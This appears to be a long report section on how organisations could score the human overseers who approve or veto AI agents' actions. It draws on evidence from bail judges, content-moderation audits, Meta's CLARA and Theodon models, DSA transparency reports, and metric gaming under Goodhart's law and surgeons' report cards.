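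Some comparisons hold whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show this for algorithms that affect two groups of people. For certain measures, they can sometimes construct an algorithm that is more accurate than the existing one for both groups, and no less fair, under every possible set of missing outcomes. A simpler comparison works for overseers. B's total cost is at most 712, compared with A's 1,000. With a shared queue, the difference must come from better decisions or luck. Luck is still plausible because a gap of 288 is only about 1.1 standard deviations.

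### Checking the assumptions

Cases may not be randomly assigned even when they appear to be. The radiology study checked whether some radiologists received older patients than others at each of its 104 VHA stations, which are local groups of hospitals and clinics. Only 44 stations passed. At some of the others, certain radiologists may have read chest X-rays only in special circumstances, or patients and radiologists may have sorted themselves between sites. The main result held in the 44 stations, with a slope of +0.34, and no combination of adjustments for patients' characteristics brought it near zero. An organisation could check its approval log in the same way by comparing the automatic risk ratings of the requests each overseer received.

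The people being compared also need comparable information. The bail judges generally decided from a standard written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers knew most of what the judges had seen. In radiology, the treating doctor shares in the diagnosis and colleagues may help read the image, so "skill" includes how well the radiologist communicates. For overseers, "skill" would include access to the files and to anyone who can explain them.

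The bail study had about 610 cases per judge. By a simple calculation, that leaves a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a judge's misconduct rate. This is larger than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well each judge performs. The scores still contain information about skill, since judges' results in the earlier and later halves of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 after correction for chance.

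Dangerous requests are much rarer than misconduct or pneumonia. Suppose 0.2% of requests are dangerous, and one overseer catches 60% of them while another catches 40%. In every 10,000 requests, the first would miss 8 dangerous ones and the second would miss 12. Each would have to answer about 50,000 requests before the expected gap between their misses reached two standard deviations, which would take four years at 50 requests per working day.

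Decision-makers' thresholds could also change over the period being scored. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. A score averaged over several years would hide such shifts.

The recorded outcome must also match what the decision-maker was trying to prevent. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) write in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges in New York City predict whether defendants will fail to appear in court. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law also counts new arrests. A judge who worried mainly about violence might look unskilled on a measure that treats every missed hearing as equally bad. But even when Angelova and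 colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studied workers who decide which calls to a child abuse hotline need investigation. Risk is usually measured by whether the authorities later remove the child from home. But a visit can also help a child who stays with the family, so judging workers by removals could make one who prompts many useful visits seem to raise false alarms. The paper uses agreement among workers to identify risks that removals don't capture. It infers that agreement statistically, even when only one worker judged each case, but warns that workers may agree because they share a bias.

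Overseers similarly veto actions that are harmless but unwanted. The way an organisation discovers harm may also favour some overseers. An overseer who checks approved actions afterwards and reports the damage will have more recorded misses than a careless colleague. Someone other than the approver should look for harm, and should check every overseer's approvals equally thoroughly.

### Randomly routing approval requests

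Developers usually approve the actions of agents they started themselves, which breaks the assumption of random assignment. One developer's agent might edit test pages while another's changes a live customer database. Developers also influence what their agents ask to do, since clear instructions may lead to fewer dangerous requests. Someone who writes good instructions could have a low incident rate without reading the approval prompts. Adjusting for the type of project would correct only for differences recorded in the log.

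A shared queue would fix this if software assigned each request at random to one of the overseers on duty before anyone saw it. The organisation would also have to count the result under that overseer's name, even if they passed the request on. Otherwise overseers could improve their records by handing difficult requests to colleagues.

The software can assign overseers single requests or whole sessions. An overseer who handles a whole session affects which requests come later, because the agent tries something else after a veto. Two overseers who began with similar sessions could soon face different requests. Routing each request separately avoids this, but the overseer then needs a record of the agent's earlier steps. Separate routing also makes it harder to assign blame when several approved actions do harm only in combination.

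Random routing adds delay, because the developer who started the agent may know that a folder is disposable, while a stranger has to find out. An organisation could limit the delay by routing only a random share of requests and choosing only overseers who know the system. The scores would still measure how well overseers judge other people's agents, and they might judge their own better or worse.

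Random routing would take years to rank individual overseers, but it could soon show whether planted requests work as a faster test. Suppose 100 overseers each answer 10,000 randomly routed requests and are also scored on planted ones. The organisation could compare the higher-scoring half with the lower-scoring half. Each half would face about 1,000 real dangerous requests. If the higher-scoring half had a true hit rate of 60% and the other half 50%, they would miss about 400 and 500 respectively, a gap of more than three standard deviations.

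## How content moderation measures its reviewers

Social media platforms mostly score their reviewers by having someone else judge the same post again. Reviewing posts is similar to overseeing AI actions in that most posts are harmless, each decision takes seconds, and removing a post corresponds to vetoing an action. But a removed post still exists, so a second person can judge whether it broke the platform's written rules as easily as for a post that stayed up. This method works without knowing what a removed post would have led to, but it doesn't show whether the decision prevented any harm.

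Platforms use four main methods, each with its own standard of truth.

| Method | What counts as the right answer | Mistakes it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Re-review by an auditor | The auditor's decision | Those the auditor also makes |
| Items with agreed answers | A label that experts settled beforehand | Those the experts also make |
| Agreement among reviewers | What other reviewers decided | Those most reviewers make |
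| Reversals on appeal | The decision on appeal | Those nobody appeals |

### Auditors and accuracy targets

*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) described how audits worked at a Phoenix office where the contractor Cognizant reviewed posts for Facebook. One reviewer, whom Newton calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random. A quality assurance (QA) worker at Cognizant judged these posts again, and Facebook's own staff checked some of the QA worker's decisions. The resulting rate of agreement was Miguel's "accuracy".

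Facebook's target was 95%, and reviewers who fell below it could lose their jobs. The office as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Later in 2019 The Verge, the technology news site that had published Newton's article, reported on another Cognizant office, in Florida. The target there was 98% and the average was about 92%, according to Business Insider.

Luck strongly affects a score based on so few decisions. The table shows how often a reviewer would fall below each target if every score came from 55 audited decisions.

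| Decisions the reviewer gets right | Chance of scoring below 95% | Chance of scoring below 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 83% | 94% |
| 95% | 52% | 77% |
| 97% | 23% | 49% |
| 99% | 2% | 11% |

Auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor is wrong about 3% of posts, a perfect reviewer will score 97% on average and miss a 98% target much of the time.

The score also gave every mistake the same weight. Reviewers had to choose both the right action and the right reason for it, so removing a murder video under the wrong rule counted against a reviewer as much as leaving it up. Some mistakes came from confusing instructions. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers told reviewers to remove a video and a few hours later told them to leave it up. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their internal news feed.

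An organisation would learn even less about overseers from a random audit, because dangerous requests are so rare. If it audited the same share of overseer B's 10,000 requests (about 370), the sample would usually contain at most one dangerous request.

### Disputes with auditors

Reviewers in Phoenix could appeal when a QA worker marked a decision wrong, which they called "getting the point back". Cognizant later made this harder by requiring a more senior colleague, known as a subject matter expert, to approve each appeal. Reviewers who had lost too many points could ask Facebook for a final ruling, but Newton heard that Cognizant sometimes fired them before Facebook had worked through its backlog.

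QA workers decided what counted as an error, so reviewers had good reason to contest every one. Cognizant banned reviewers from lobbying QA workers in person, but two former QA workers said it happened regularly. One said that reviewers had waited by his car and threatened to beat him up, and that he began bringing a gun to work. A report from New York University's Stern business school also describes disputes with QA workers as draining reviewers' time and attention and making the workplace more rancorous.

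Newton's account relies on interviews with a dozen current and former employees. A Facebook spokeswoman said their stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. Five workers told Newton, with their boss beside them, that they felt safe and supported.

Even honest appeals can distort the score, because reviewers only contest audit findings that count against them. Suppose a reviewer makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 audited decisions, so their true accuracy is 94%. The auditor misses 20 of the mistakes and wrongly marks 15 correct decisions as errors, which gives a score of 94.5%. If the reviewer appeals those 15 and wins every time, the score rises to 96%, which is above the 95% target.

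"Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel told Newton. If he and the auditor both made the mistake of allowing an obvious sale of heroin, he said, the audit would count his decision as correct.

### Items with agreed answers

A platform can avoid some of these disputes by settling the correct answers before testing reviewers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of posts labelled by experts, who resolve any disagreements among themselves. Pinterest compares the decisions of ordinary reviewers and AI models with these labels. Each label applies to one version of the rules, so when the rules change, the experts relabel the whole set. Pinterest can then see how many correct answers have changed before it looks at anyone's new score.

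Expert time is expensive, so software picks posts that differ most from those already in the set. The golden set for adult content also has a good balance of posts that break the rules and posts that don't, which makes it efficient for measuring both hits and false alarms. But people miss more targets when targets are rare, as research on airport screeners showed, so reviewers may miss more violations in their ordinary queue, where violations are rarer.

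One of Pinterest's measures is informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The company doesn't publish absolute scores, so the table shows the difference from a single non-expert reviewer, in percentage points.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5, prompt to minimise false alarms | −10.3 | −0.5 | −9.8 |
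| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | +47.7 | −25.3 |

If Pinterest had compared only hit rates, it would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro far above its human reviewers, even though the model removed many more harmless posts than they did. Changing GPT-5's prompt made it much less ready to call a post a violation, so organisations should score each prompt as a separate AI overseer. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

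### Agreement corrected for chance

Pinterest also measures how consistently its reviewers apply the rules, using Cohen's kappa, a two-person relative of Fleiss' kappa that corrects for chance agreement with the same formula. The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* gives the example of two people who label images by each rolling a die and saying "yes" only on a six. They agree 72% of the time.

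Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts. Both remove the same 20 and keep the same 940, and each removes another 20 that the other keeps. They agree on 96% of posts, enough to meet Facebook's 95% target. Each removes 4% of posts, so by chance they would agree on 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Kappa can be close to zero even for useful overseers. If two people had B's hit rate and false-alarm rate and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 94% of requests but have a kappa of 0.02. Each would stop 60% of the dangerous requests, but kappa is low because nearly all their vetoes would be false alarms, raised on different requests. But two overseers who vetoed every command containing the word "delete" and approved everything else would have a kappa of 1, even if they let through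 every data leak.

Tian and colleagues therefore look at kappa and correctness together. If kappa is low, the rules may be ambiguous or the training may have failed. If kappa is high but reviewers often disagree with the golden set, they have probably all misunderstood the same rule, and the company should retrain everyone on it.

Experts can disagree as well. The Google blog describes a measure called cross-replication reliability, which calculates a kappa between ordinary reviewers and experts. Dividing it by the square root of the product of each group's own kappa corrects for inconsistency within the groups. If kappa is 0.50 between the groups, 0.50 among reviewers and 0.80 among experts, the corrected value is 0.50 ÷ √(0.50 × 0.80), or 0.79. Much of the disagreement then comes from individual inconsistency, and the reviewers' combined judgment is much closer to the experts' than the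 uncorrected 0.50 suggests. A corrected value well below 1 would suggest that the two groups understand the rules differently.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A low kappa doesn't show which reviewer is making the mistakes. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates without an answer key. Its yes-or-no version estimates the share of posts that break the rules, how often each reviewer catches them, and how often each reviewer correctly clears a harmless post (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022, *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*).

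Suppose three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, judge the same 1,000 posts. The method works as follows:

1. **Guess the true labels.** A simple starting point is the majority vote. At least two reviewers want to remove 299 posts, so the first guess is that those 299 are violations and the other 701 are harmless.
2. **Estimate each reviewer's error rates from the guesses.** Ana removed 264 of the 299 supposed violations and 35 of the 701 supposedly harmless posts, so her hit rate is 88% and her false-alarm rate 5%. Ben and Cleo each have a hit rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 16%.
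3. **Revise the guesses.** Take the 35 posts that Ben and Cleo removed but Ana kept. For a violation, the probability of this pattern is 0.299 × 0.117 × 0.793 × 0.793, or 0.0220, where 0.117 is Ana's miss rate. For a harmless post it is 0.701 × 0.950 × 0.161 × 0.161, or 0.0173. The chance that such a post is a violation is therefore 0.0220 ÷ (0.0220 + 0.0173), or 56%, instead of the 100% that the majority vote assumed.
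4. **Repeat.** Use the new probabilities to estimate the error rates again, counting each of those 35 posts as 0.56 of a violation. Continue until the numbers stop changing.

The table shows the estimated chance that a post is a violation at each stage.

| Who removed the post | Posts | Majority vote | After one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 140 | 100% | 99% | Over 99% |
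| Ana and one other | 124 | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Ben and Cleo | 35 | 100% | 56% | 21% |
| Ana alone | 35 | 0% | 32% | 73% |
| Ben alone or Cleo alone | 226 | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Nobody | 440 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In the final estimate, Ana has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the other two reviewers each have rates of 70% and 20%. Her vote therefore outweighs theirs combined. A score based on agreement with the majority would have penalised her for all 70 posts on which she disagreed with both of them.

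The method assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Cleo had learned the same wrong rule from the same trainer, the method could treat their agreement as evidence that Ana was the unreliable one. The votes of three reviewers can't reveal this problem. The model has seven unknowns (a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each reviewer, plus the share of violations), and the eight voting patterns provide just enough information to estimate them, with none left to test the assumption. Like the methods for scoring reports without known outcomes, the model needs some posts with trustworthy labels as a check.

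### CLARA and Theodon at Meta

Meta, Facebook's parent company, built two systems on this model. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, which estimates a table of error rates for each reviewer. For each true category of post, the table gives the probability that the reviewer will choose each possible label. CLARA can also treat a machine-learning classifier's score as the opinion of an additional reviewer.

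Facebook used CLARA to request more reviews of a post when the first ones left too much doubt. Facebook reports that in one deployment this saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. The saving shows that CLARA was useful for allocating work, but it doesn't prove that its scores for individual reviewers were right. Nguyen and colleagues report that CLARA assessed reviewers accurately in their experiments.

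CLARA gave each reviewer fixed error rates, although people make more mistakes on difficult posts. A reviewer whose queue contains mostly borderline cases could therefore look worse than an equally skilled colleague. In the 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues introduced Theodon, which lets the share of violations and each reviewer's error rates vary with the classifier's score. It assumes these rates change smoothly, so a reviewer's record on posts with a score of 0.6 helps estimate their error rates at 0.7.

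This is useful because even a long record has gaps. In a public dataset of film-review sentences that people had labelled as positive or negative, the busiest worker had judged so few positive sentences with low classifier scores that a hit rate for them could not be calculated directly. Theodon estimated one from the neighbouring scores and gave a wider margin of error where data was scarce. It also showed that as the classifier's score rose, the worker became better at recognising positive sentences and worse at recognising negative ones.

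The same dataset had known answers, so the researchers could compare methods for finding the true labels. The table shows results with three labels per sentence. The score measures how well a method ranks positive sentences above negative ones, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.893 |
| Fixed error rates, classifier score ignored | 0.928 |
| Fixed error rates, share of positives varies with classifier score | 0.960 |
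| Theodon: both vary with classifier score | 0.965 |

Most of the improvement came from using the classifier to estimate how likely a sentence was to be positive. Letting people's error rates vary added little to the accuracy of the labels, although it may matter more for comparing people with different queues. The researchers tested the estimated error rates mainly in simulations based on Meta's data, where they knew the true rates.

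Meta put Theodon into production and used its estimates to monitor reviewers. Both systems need several people to judge the same post, and Theodon typically uses up to three. An organisation could score overseers the same way by having several people judge each request in a sample and using the automatic risk rating in place of the classifier's score. The sample would need to be very large because dangerous requests are rare.

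### AI models as auditors

By 2026 Pinterest was using AI models for much of its checking of posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for more than a year. A language model labels a sample of posts to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break the rules. This is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Experts check the model against a golden set (posts with trusted labels) before launch, and people still review a random sample of its labels.

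The system measures the platform as a whole and does not score individual reviewers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a research survey, comes closer to scoring individuals. It suggests that language models could read a moderator's written decision and flag vague criticism, misunderstandings of the post or an unprofessional tone. The survey bases this suggestion on a tool for academic peer review, which is weak evidence that the method works for moderators. A moderator can also write a good explanation for a wrong decision.

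False alarms are the main obstacle to using AI models as auditors when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. Auditing overseers would have the same problem. Suppose an AI auditor rechecks B's 9,688 approvals, finds 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It would flag about 7 real misses and 97 safe approvals. If the organisation counted every flag as a miss, 93% of the misses on B's record would be the auditor's errors.

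The auditor could still save an expert a great deal of work. By investigating only the 104 flagged approvals, the expert would find 7 of B's 8 misses without reading the other 9,584. This depends on the auditor noticing what B overlooked. If the same model had already screened the requests before B saw them, the remaining dangers would be the ones it tends to miss. A different model, or one with access to more files, would be a better auditor.

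### Reversals on appeal

When a platform removes a post, the author usually finds out and can appeal. An author has no reason to appeal when the platform wrongly leaves a post up, so authors' appeals reveal only false alarms. With AI agents, a developer might appeal a veto that held up their work but probably wouldn't appeal an approval, so Overseer A, who never vetoes anything, would have no decisions overturned.

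Appeals don't reliably measure a reviewer's false alarms, because some people complain more readily than others. Suppose one reviewer wrongly removes 50 posts and half the authors appeal successfully, while another wrongly removes 100 and a fifth do. The first has 25 reversals and the second has 20, so the first looks worse despite wrongly removing half as many posts.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy uses reversals on appeal to examine a platform as a whole. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests more wrongful removals, but Davy explains that nobody can calculate the share of removals that were wrong, because many people never appeal.

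Some appeals do catch posts that a platform wrongly left up. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), people can take disputes with platforms to independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, also accepts complaints about posts that haven't been removed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them, Courthouse News reports. The overturn rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

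These figures don't measure reviewers' error rates, because they cover only posts that someone saw, reported and then disputed, and software may have made some of the original decisions. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the centre disagreed with the platform. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that the centre also rules for the user when a platform fails to send it the content.

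### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Davy points out that the law doesn't require this for human reviewers. In 2019 a panel of independent experts advised Facebook to publish the precision and recall of both human and automated decisions. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is another name for the hit rate. More than six years later, Meta had still not followed this advice.

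TikTok's reports show how little can be learned from a single accuracy figure. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported a precision of 97.6% for automated decisions, according to Social Media Today. The two figures may measure different things, so the drop does not necessarily mean that moderation got worse. Precision also leaves out violations that stayed up, so a system that removed only the most obvious 1% of violations could have a precision of 100%.

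In the first half of 2026, automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's removals without human review, and the company had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If software handles the clear cases, the remaining moderators probably see harder ones, so their accuracy could fall even if they are as skilled as before.

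Platforms published the first transparency reports in a common EU format in early 2026, covering the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the format as a way to compare platforms and check their reports against the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight large platforms against 630 million database entries and found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight.

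Earlier research that Trujillo and colleagues cite found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but that their database entries did not describe the decisions as fully automated. Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate for human reviewers unless the records reliably separate human decisions from automated ones.

### Following the rules and preventing harm

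An auditor who checks reviewers' decisions against the rules measures how well the reviewers follow those rules, even when the rules allow harm. Facebook's rules at the time permitted a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised, because autism was not a protected characteristic. Miguel, a reviewer, found the post offensive but left it up. If he had removed it, an auditor applying the rules correctly would have marked his decision wrong.

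Accuracy scores also count a post that nobody sees the same as one that millions see. Pinterest's measure of prevalence is closer to harm because it weights each violation by its views:

prevalence = views of posts that break the rules ÷ views of all posts

Dobi and colleagues report that prevalence is only weakly correlated with the user reports that Pinterest confirms. A platform that judged its reviewers by complaints could therefore overlook violations that many people saw but few reported. Prevalence weights violations by how often they are viewed, and an organisation could similarly weight an overseer's misses by the stakes of each request.

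Auditors of approvals would also have to judge whether an action was dangerous, as well as whether the overseer followed the approval policy. Checking compliance is quick, but the policy may not mention a command that sends customer records to an outside server. To judge the danger, the auditor needs either the files and enough time to work out what the command would do, or a copy of the system in which to run it.

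Since that takes longer than rereading a post, the organisation has to choose its audits carefully. Pinterest samples posts with a probability that depends on their views and a risk score, then weights the results by the inverse of that probability. Across three policy areas, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. If a risk rating worked as well for approvals, an audit of 370 of B's requests would include about 4 to 8 dangerous ones, compared with an average of less than one in a random sample of the same size. But the audit would rarely include dangerous requests that the software rated as safe, so the organisation would still need a separate random sample to measure how often the risk rating was wrong.

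## How being scored changes decisions: theory and measured effects

Metric pressure is the effect of a score on the behaviour of the person being scored. It can make the score less accurate and the work worse. For example, when moderators' jobs depended on agreeing with an auditor, some tried to change the auditor's mind. Overseers of AI agents would face the same pressure as soon as their pay or position depended on a number from the approval log.

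### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s, statistical relationships that central banks relied on in monetary policy broke down, and they seemed to break down most for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a 1975 conference in Sydney that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he meant it as a humorous throwaway line. People now use the term "Goodhart's law" more broadly, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to any metric that can improve a system but stops helping, or does harm, when people push it too far.

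The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police departments solve. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed. This made the statistic less accurate and led courts to punish those burglars too lightly.

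*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) illustrates Goodhart's law with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check of past death records would have identified him in 1988. But if Shipman had known how many deaths would raise an alarm, he would probably have stayed below that number. For the same reason, a pattern that separates good overseers from poor ones in an old approval log may disappear once overseers know that the organisation is looking for it.

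### Paying for the part that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a model of work with several tasks to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they can measure some of the results. Suppose an overseer spends m hours a day on work that the organisation measures, such as answering requests, and u hours on work that it doesn't, such as opening files to find out what a command would do. The overseer's pay is:

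pay = w + b × m

Here w is a fixed wage and b is a bonus for each measured hour. The overseer doesn't mind working up to 8 hours, and the personal cost of working more or less depends only on the total:

cost = ½ × (m + u − 8)²

Without a bonus, the overseer works 8 hours and is willing to divide them however the organisation asks. With a bonus, moving an hour from u to m raises the overseer's pay by b and takes no extra effort, so the overseer moves every hour to m. The overseer then adds hours until the added burden of working a little longer equals the added pay, which gives m = 8 + b and u = 0.

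Suppose the work is worth m × u to the organisation, where m is the hours the overseer spends answering requests, which are measured, and u is the hours spent opening files, which are not. The work then has no value if either part is missing. On a fixed wage, the overseer spends four hours on each part and the work is worth 16. With a bonus of 1, the overseer spends nine hours answering requests and none opening files, so the work is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the unmeasured part is essential in this way, even for workers who don't mind an uncertain income.

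The result is extreme because an hour of one task replaces an hour of the other exactly, and because the overseer has no preference between them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for cases in which workers do some of the unmeasured work without being paid extra for it. The best bonus for the measured task is then:

b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + risk term)

B₁ is the value of a little more measured effort, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort. C₁₂ shows how much harder effort on one task makes extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ shows how quickly extra unmeasured effort gets harder as the worker does more of it. The risk term grows with the noise in the score and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller. It can be zero even when the score is perfectly accurate. If doing one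 task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger.

One reason to score overseers on planted cases that look like real requests is that overseers who can't tell the two apart can't save their attention for the planted ones. A bonus for the number of requests answered discourages careful reading, since every minute spent reading a script lowers the bonus.

The model also implies that employers should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another. An organisation could score the people who clear routine requests and pay a fixed wage to those who investigate unusual ones.

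Pay in fast-food restaurants fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, but a manager paid by monthly sales would not. This support is indirect because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as how much of their own money they have at stake.

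### Surgeons' report cards

Public report cards on heart surgeons provide a direct test. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons that November. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared trends in these two states with trends in the rest of the country in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using 1987 to 1994 records of older patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme.

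Because surgeons can usually choose whom to operate on but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, the researchers followed all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, as well as all bypass patients. They measured how ill patients were by how much was spent on their hospital care in the previous year. After the report cards began, the average illness of bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states, while that of heart attack patients did not.

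The table shows the estimated effect on patients over the following year.

| Patients | Outcome | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All bypass patients | Death | About 1 lower |
| Heart attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before | Readmission with heart failure | About 0.2 lower |
| Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before | Readmission with heart failure | A little over 2 higher |
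| The same group | Another heart attack | Roughly half a point higher |
| The same group | Death | 0.8 higher, or no clear change, depending on the assumed start date |

Dranove and colleagues attribute the lower mortality among New York's bypass patients under report cards to the shift towards healthier patients. Earlier studies had found the same result and concluded that the report cards saved lives. Heart attack patients received more bypass operations overall, but all of the increase went to people who had been relatively healthy. Sicker patients received fewer angioplasties, another procedure for opening blocked arteries, and healthier and sicker patients alike waited longer for treatment.

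Doctors' accounts fit this explanation. In a survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Adjusting for illness did not remove the temptation to avoid sicker patients, and Dranove and colleagues suggest three reasons. A surgeon knows things about a patient that aren't in the database. Weak surgeons can conceal their lack of skill by choosing healthy patients, who do well almost regardless of who operates. Even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation, while a few lucky survivals improve it much less. All three reasons would apply to an overseer scored on incidents. The overseer sees details that the automatic risk rating misses, skill matters little on routine requests,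 and harm is so rare that one extra incident can change a year's score.

The report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals in the two states began to treat a larger share of the sickest patients, which suggests that patients and hospitals became better matched. Dranove and colleagues warn that they observed at most the first four years, and that hospitals might have improved in the longer run. The study also covers only two states with report cards, although the harm to sicker patients remained large when the researchers compared those two states with just three neighbouring ones.

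The pressure may come from publishing the scores. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites work by Dranove and colleagues and by Chen and Meinecke, and concludes that report cards appear to change quality and patient selection only when they are public. An organisation that showed overseers their scores in private might see less gaming, but also less improvement.

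### Targets in the English health service

In 2001 England began publishing annual star ratings for public health care organisations, each based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers could lose their jobs over a poor rating. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish such ratings or tie performance assessments to direct rewards or penalties, so Bevan and Hood could use them for comparison. The table shows some of the improvements that English organisations reported, alongside evidence of manipulation.

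| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than 4 hours in the emergency department | Share of patients over the limit fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside or cancelled operations while performance was under measurement |
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | The worst ambulance services rose from about 40% in 1999–2000 to nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of services had "corrected" response times to less than 8 minutes |
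| Wait no more than 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody in England was over the limit by March 2003, compared with 10% to 22% of waiting patients elsewhere in the UK | Auditors found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 organisations they checked |

Some services' records showed an implausible spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified slightly slower responses. An organisation could look for similar spikes in an approval log. If it required overseers to spend at least ten seconds on each request, a cluster of decisions at eleven seconds would suggest that they were timing their decisions to meet the minimum.

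The most serious harm came from neglecting work that had no target. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort from unmeasured to measured work.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because no one systematically audited the data. Patient surveys suggest that some of it was. The share of surveyed emergency patients who said they had been within the four-hour limit rose from 69% to 77% in the two years to 2004–05, though official figures for 2004–05 put the share at 96%. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE article about Bevan's research at the school, has no doubt that the targets worked and writes that English waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

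A target can also discourage people from doing better than it requires. Ambulance services that had to reach 75% of patients within eight minutes aimed for little more than that, and some allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more patients in time. Bevan and Hood compare these services with Soviet factories, whose managers avoided beating a target by much because planners would then raise the next one. Overseers who must catch 80% of planted cases might similarly make less effort once they are safely above that rate.

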